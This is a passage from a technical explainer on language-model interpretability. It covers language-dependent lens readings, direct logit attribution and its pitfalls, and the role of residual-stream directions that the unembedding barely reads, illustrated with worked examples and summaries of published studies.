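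Each feature is a direction in the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, finds the features by learning to rebuild each row of W_U from at most 256 of them. Its training also penalizes errors in the top token's logit, measured on final states from English text. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and the final state, so it splits into a contribution from each feature plus a remainder. In the "bug" example, the features contribute 20.43 logits and the remainder −0.06, and the leading features concern software defects.

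The method is approximate. Across six models, the features alone gave the correct sign for 93% of the logit differences tested, with a median error of 10%. But when He and colleagues replaced the whole W_U of Gemma-4-E2B with its rebuilt version, the top token stayed the same for only 33% of states.

### Does the reading belong to the state or to the lens?

A fitted lens depends on the texts used to fit it. He et al. fitted one Jacobian lens for Ministral-3-8B on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same states from 80 prompts. They also fitted a second lens for each language on different texts, to see how much the choice of texts matters within one language.

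| Lenses compared (Ministral-3-8B) | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese: different top token | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and English: different top token | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese: different top token | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| English and Chinese: same dominant feature | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |

A second English–Chinese pair gave almost the same results. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer, and fitting them on 300 texts instead of 100 barely changed this. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87%, so the disagreement isn't limited to languages with different scripts.

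In one example, Qwen3.5-9B was prompted in Chinese for the capital of the UK. The English lens decoded the layer 26 state as "London", and the Chinese lens decoded the same state as 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. The same feature contributed most to both scores.

As a simplified example, suppose the row for "London" is the sum of a feature for the city and a feature for English words, and the row for 伦敦 is the sum of the same city feature and a feature for Chinese words. If the English lens produces a state that scores 5 on the city feature, 1 on English and 0.5 on Chinese, "London" scores 6 and 伦敦 scores 5.5. If the Chinese lens swaps the English and Chinese scores, 伦敦 scores 6 and "London" scores 5.5. The top token changes, but most of both tokens' scores still comes from the city feature.

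When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature dominated both scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. Fitting a lens on texts in another language therefore often changes the word more than the meaning, but sometimes changes both. The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained, so another training run could divide the same score differently.

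The results from He and colleagues weaken one argument for the claim that models "think in English". Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Before the answer 大 ("big"), the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and the researchers suggested that the model in some sense "thinks in English". But a lens fitted on Chinese might show Chinese words for the same state, so the language of the words isn't enough to support this.

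Gurnee and colleagues also had causal evidence. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"), so the model used something along those directions. But if the directions for "big" and 大 share a large component for size, as those for "London" and 伦敦 share one for the city, the swap could work through that shared meaning and would not show that the computation was in English.

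The logit lens needs no fitting texts, but it has a bias toward English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same states in models of varying multilingual ability. The logit lens gave the most weight to English. The tuned lens gave more to the language of the task, as did a method that avoids W_U and compares each state with clusters of states from texts in each language. The tuned lens may do this because it skips ahead to the output. The result also depends on the model, since the same measure based on the logit lens showed English as a stronger competitor in Llama-2-7B than in the more multilingual Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B.

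Some evidence for an English stage doesn't rely on W_U. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. On English-to-Nynorsk prompts (Nynorsk is a written form of Norwegian), the probability the lens gave to English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Patching also showed the model starting to default to English and other common Latin-script languages at about layer 16. Because the two methods agree, the English stage in that model is unlikely to be a product of the lens alone. The results support a temporary preference for English output, a narrower claim than that the model reasons in English.

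## Direct logit attribution and the directions W_U barely reads

The logit lens applies W_U to the whole residual stream partway through the model. Direct logit attribution (DLA) applies it to each component's output separately. Because the final state is the sum of these outputs and the token's embedding, and W_U is linear, the logits are a sum too:

W_U h = W_U (embedding) + W_U (output of head 1) + … + W_U (output of last MLP layer)

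In the cat and dog example, suppose the final state (1, 2) comes from an embedding, one attention head and one MLP layer. Without normalization, they contribute:

| Component | Output | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "dog" | "dog" minus "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| MLP layer | (−0.5, 1.5) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

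The head raises the logit of "dog" by 1.5 and that of "cat" by 2, so it favours "cat" by 0.5. Since only differences between logits affect the probabilities, researchers usually attribute a logit difference. The last column is the dot product of each output with (−1, 1), the difference between the two tokens' rows. "Dog" ends up with the higher logit because of the MLP layer.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of projection to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They first found the relevant heads with an intervention called path patching. For each head, they replaced the output it sends directly to the logits with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. Three late heads favoured the correct name, and two worked against it. They then took the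 dot product of each head's output with the two names' unembedding vectors. The more the three helpful heads attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (the correlation was above 0.81), as one would expect of heads that copy names.

DLA needs only one run of the model, which makes it an attractive first step. But a component's contribution to the logits doesn't always measure how much the component matters.

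### Contribution and removal

DLA divides every component's output by the normalization scale of the complete final state, but removing a component changes that scale. With RMSNorm and learned weights of one, the scale in the example is 1.58, so DLA gives the head a contribution of −0.5/1.58, or −0.32. Subtracting the head's output leaves a state of (0, 1.5), whose scale is 1.06. "Dog" then leads "cat" by 1.41 instead of 0.63. The head had therefore lowered the difference by 0.78, more than twice the DLA figure.

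Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that LayerNorm leaves their dot products wrongly scaled, but say that more complicated approximations gave similar results. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each head in GPT-2 small, they compared DLA with the direct effect, which is the change in the correct token's logit when the head's output is subtracted from the final state. Over 1,000 passages, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

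The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 small in which a constant replaces each LayerNorm's divisor. The error in this model was zero because the two formulas become identical. A model fine-tuned for as long with its LayerNorm intact had an error of 58%. These figures are for single logits. Part of the error may be common to all tokens, and that part would cancel in a logit difference.

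DLA shows how the parts of a final state add up to a prediction, and its contributions always sum to the total. In the example, the embedding contributes −0.32, the head −0.32 and the MLP layer 1.26, which sum to 0.63 apart from rounding. Direct effects show what would happen if one part were missing, and they need not sum to the total. Here they are −0.40, −0.78 and 1.53, which sum to only 0.35.

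Neither number measures the effect of disabling a component during the run, because later layers can then change their output in response. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the correct name, "backup" heads that don't normally copy it started copying it. A head's contribution can therefore be much larger than the drop caused by disabling it.

### Contributions that cancel

Suppose an early head in the example had also added (−1, 1) to the stream, and a later head had added (1, −1). The final state would be the same, but DLA would list contributions of 2 and −2 to the lead of "dog". Each would look as important as the MLP layer's contribution, although the two cancel and leave the output unchanged.

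Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some components clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 91% of one first-layer head's output. Most of the erasure stopped when the researchers subtracted that output from the input that determines what the six heads write, so the later heads were responding to the early head rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

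The cancellation also showed up in DLA. Janiak and colleagues measured how much the early head and the erasure each contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens in 30 texts. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasure offset about 61% of the early head's contribution on average.

They then looked for prompts on which DLA would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and DLA attributes much of this difference to the early head. To test whether the head's contribution depended on the prompt, they replaced the head's input with its input from unrelated text. Its contribution to "bottom" hardly changed across 300 such texts, so it can't have been based on the prompt's content. The same test greatly changed the contributions of other heads with high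 DLA scores.

A constant push towards "bottom" could affect the output if nothing cancelled it, so the argument depends on both the evidence of erasure and the patching test. The head may also do something useful before later heads erase its output. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because averaging over them can cancel spurious contributions. They also recommend combining DLA with activation patching, which also captures effects through later layers. Their evidence doesn't show how common the problem is, because it covers one head in one small model and they chose the four test prompts to suit that head.

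### Directions with little effect on the logits

A component can also have a contribution close to zero and still matter. Some directions in the residual stream hardly change the logits at all, and the singular value decomposition finds them. It writes the matrix as

W_U = Σ σ_i a_i v_iᵀ

where the v_i are d_model directions in the residual stream, all at right angles to one another. These are the singular directions. Moving the state by one unit along v_i changes the logits in the pattern a_i, and the singular value σ_i is the length of that change. If σ_i is zero, the direction belongs to the null space of W_U and has no effect on the logits.

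Papers often use "null space" more loosely, for directions with small singular values. In GPT-2 small, the smallest dozen or so of the 768 singular values are close to zero. Other studies use the term for the bottom 5% of directions, a less extreme group. In the ten models that Xu studied, the average squared singular value in this group was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies neurons in the last MLP layer that write almost entirely into this approximate null space. The paper calls them entropy neurons because they change how spread out the prediction is. Their output makes the final state longer, so the normalization divides by a larger number and all the logit differences shrink.

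For example, suppose the state has a third coordinate that W_U ignores. With RMSNorm, the state (1, 2, 0) gives "dog" a lead of 0.77. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 3), the lead falls to 0.46, so the model is less confident, but the order of the tokens is the same. DLA holds the scale fixed, so it assigns the neuron a contribution of zero.

Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-2. Baroni and colleagues supported the explanation by disabling three of them in GPT-2 medium. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

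These directions can also affect the output through attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to often puts its attention on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that an early MLP layer in LLaMA-2 13B writes a very large vector at the first position, almost entirely within the 5% of directions that W_U reads least. Later heads use this vector as a sink, and the last layers erase it.

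Removing these directions from the residual stream after an early or middle layer sharply raised the loss. But most of the extra damage disappeared when Cancedda instead swapped their contents between texts. The swap leaves the first token unchanged, because every text starts with the same token. Cancedda concluded that these directions mainly support attention sinks.

### Small changes that decide the prediction

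Entropy neurons and attention sinks act on the output indirectly, through the normalization and later heads. Xu asked whether the smallest singular directions also matter directly, through W_U itself. In Xu's example, a sentence about pouring milk could end in either "cup" or "glass". Raising both logits by the same large amount doesn't change the choice between them, but slightly shifting one relative to the other can reverse it.

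Xu therefore distinguishes two measures. Logit distance is how far a change moves the logits, counting all tokens equally. Prediction change is how much it alters the probabilities, measured by the KL divergence. For small changes, both are sums over pairs of tokens, where Δ is the change in a pair's logit difference, p and p′ are the two tokens' probabilities, and V is the size of the vocabulary:

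logit distance = (1/V) Σ Δ²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ p p′ Δ²

Nearly all the pairs in the first sum involve implausible tokens. The second gives most weight to pairs of likely ones.

The cat and dog example shows how the measures can disagree. After subtracting the average row from W_U, its singular directions are (0.71, 0.71), with a singular value of 1.73, and (0.71, −0.71), with a singular value of 1. Moving the final state by one unit along each gives:

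| Change to the state | Change in logits of "cat", "dog", "the" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.73 |
| Along the larger direction | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 0.73 |
| Along the smaller direction | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0.40 |

The larger direction mainly separates "the" from the two nouns, and "the" was already very unlikely. The smaller one moves the logits less, but it makes "cat" the top token.

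Xu tested whether real models behave this way, using seven Pythia models, two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In 1,024 web texts per model, Xu replaced the final state's component in the bottom 5% of directions with its average over other texts, and compared the effects with those of random changes of the same length. The changes in the bottom directions moved the logits less than the random changes did in every model, but on average they altered the prediction and raised the loss several times as much. They changed the top token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. Xu held the normalization's scale fixed to isolate the direct route, but the effects on the prediction and the loss remained when the scale could change.

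The reason seems to be that likely tokens differ along these directions more than the vocabulary as a whole does. If the difference between two tokens' rows pointed in a random direction, about 5% of its squared length would lie in the bottom group. For the two most likely tokens early in a web text, the share was 18% to 28%. Much of this is because the tokens are common. Pairs of generally probable tokens also had a high share, though the share for the two most likely tokens was still 1.29 to 1.59 times as large.

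The effect varied widely around this average. Relative to how far they moved the logits, changes in the bottom directions affected the prediction more than random ones in 83% to 93% of texts. But because they moved the logits less, their total effect was larger in only 47% to 68% of texts. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss, and the median text had hardly any. The largest singular directions also matter, since removing the top 5% raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom 5% in nine of the ten models.

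Other studies found little harm from removing the smallest directions. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing about 5% of them at the final layer preserved the top rankings of the tokens that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B generated. Joshi and colleagues, cited by Xu, removed the smallest 5% to 15% and found task accuracy largely unchanged.

When Xu repeated the removal from *HARP* on web text with Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47% of cases, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. Xu's prompts and scoring differed from those of Hu and colleagues, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap between their results. The results don't contradict each other, because task accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change.

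The choice of measure therefore matters for DLA. Attributing the logit difference between "cup" and "glass" counts whatever a component contributes along the directions with the smallest singular values, but ranking components by how far they move all the logits would undervalue those contributions.

### A role in using the context

Xu studied only the final state. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, intervened in the middle of the model, where later layers can still use what these directions contain. They paired each question with a passage that contradicts a well-known fact, so the model had to answer from either the passage or its memory. At layers 20 to 23, they shuffled the components in the bottom 5% of directions among all token positions except the first, which they left unchanged to keep the attention sink intact.

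As a control, they shuffled enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to do the same damage to predictions on ordinary text. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the target answer. The target is the passage's answer in NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, and the true answer in Cities, which tests factual recall without a passage.

| Model and test | No change | Middle directions shuffled | Smallest directions shuffled |
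|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Qwen3-8B, the shuffle made the model much less likely to follow the passage but left factual recall nearly intact. The effect in Llama was in the same direction but much weaker. On NQ-Swap, the remembered answer and an unrelated wrong answer became more likely by almost the same amount, so the shuffle seems to have weakened the model's use of the passage rather than strengthened its memory.

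The recall questions have no passage to scramble, which could exaggerate the contrast. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Kuleshova and colleagues gave the models a string of random tokens, repeated once, and swapped the components between different strings at the same position. Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy fell nearly to zero for a wide range of layers, while the control left it largely intact. Llama's accuracy again fell less.

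These results suggest that attention sinks are not the only important function of the smallest directions. Cancedda found that swapping or shuffling the components at positions after the first token usually had little effect on average loss on ordinary text. The two findings are compatible because average loss can miss damage to a specific ability, such as using information from a passage. The logit lens would also largely miss what these directions contain, since it relies on W_U. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the directions influence where later heads attend, but have not identified the mechanism.
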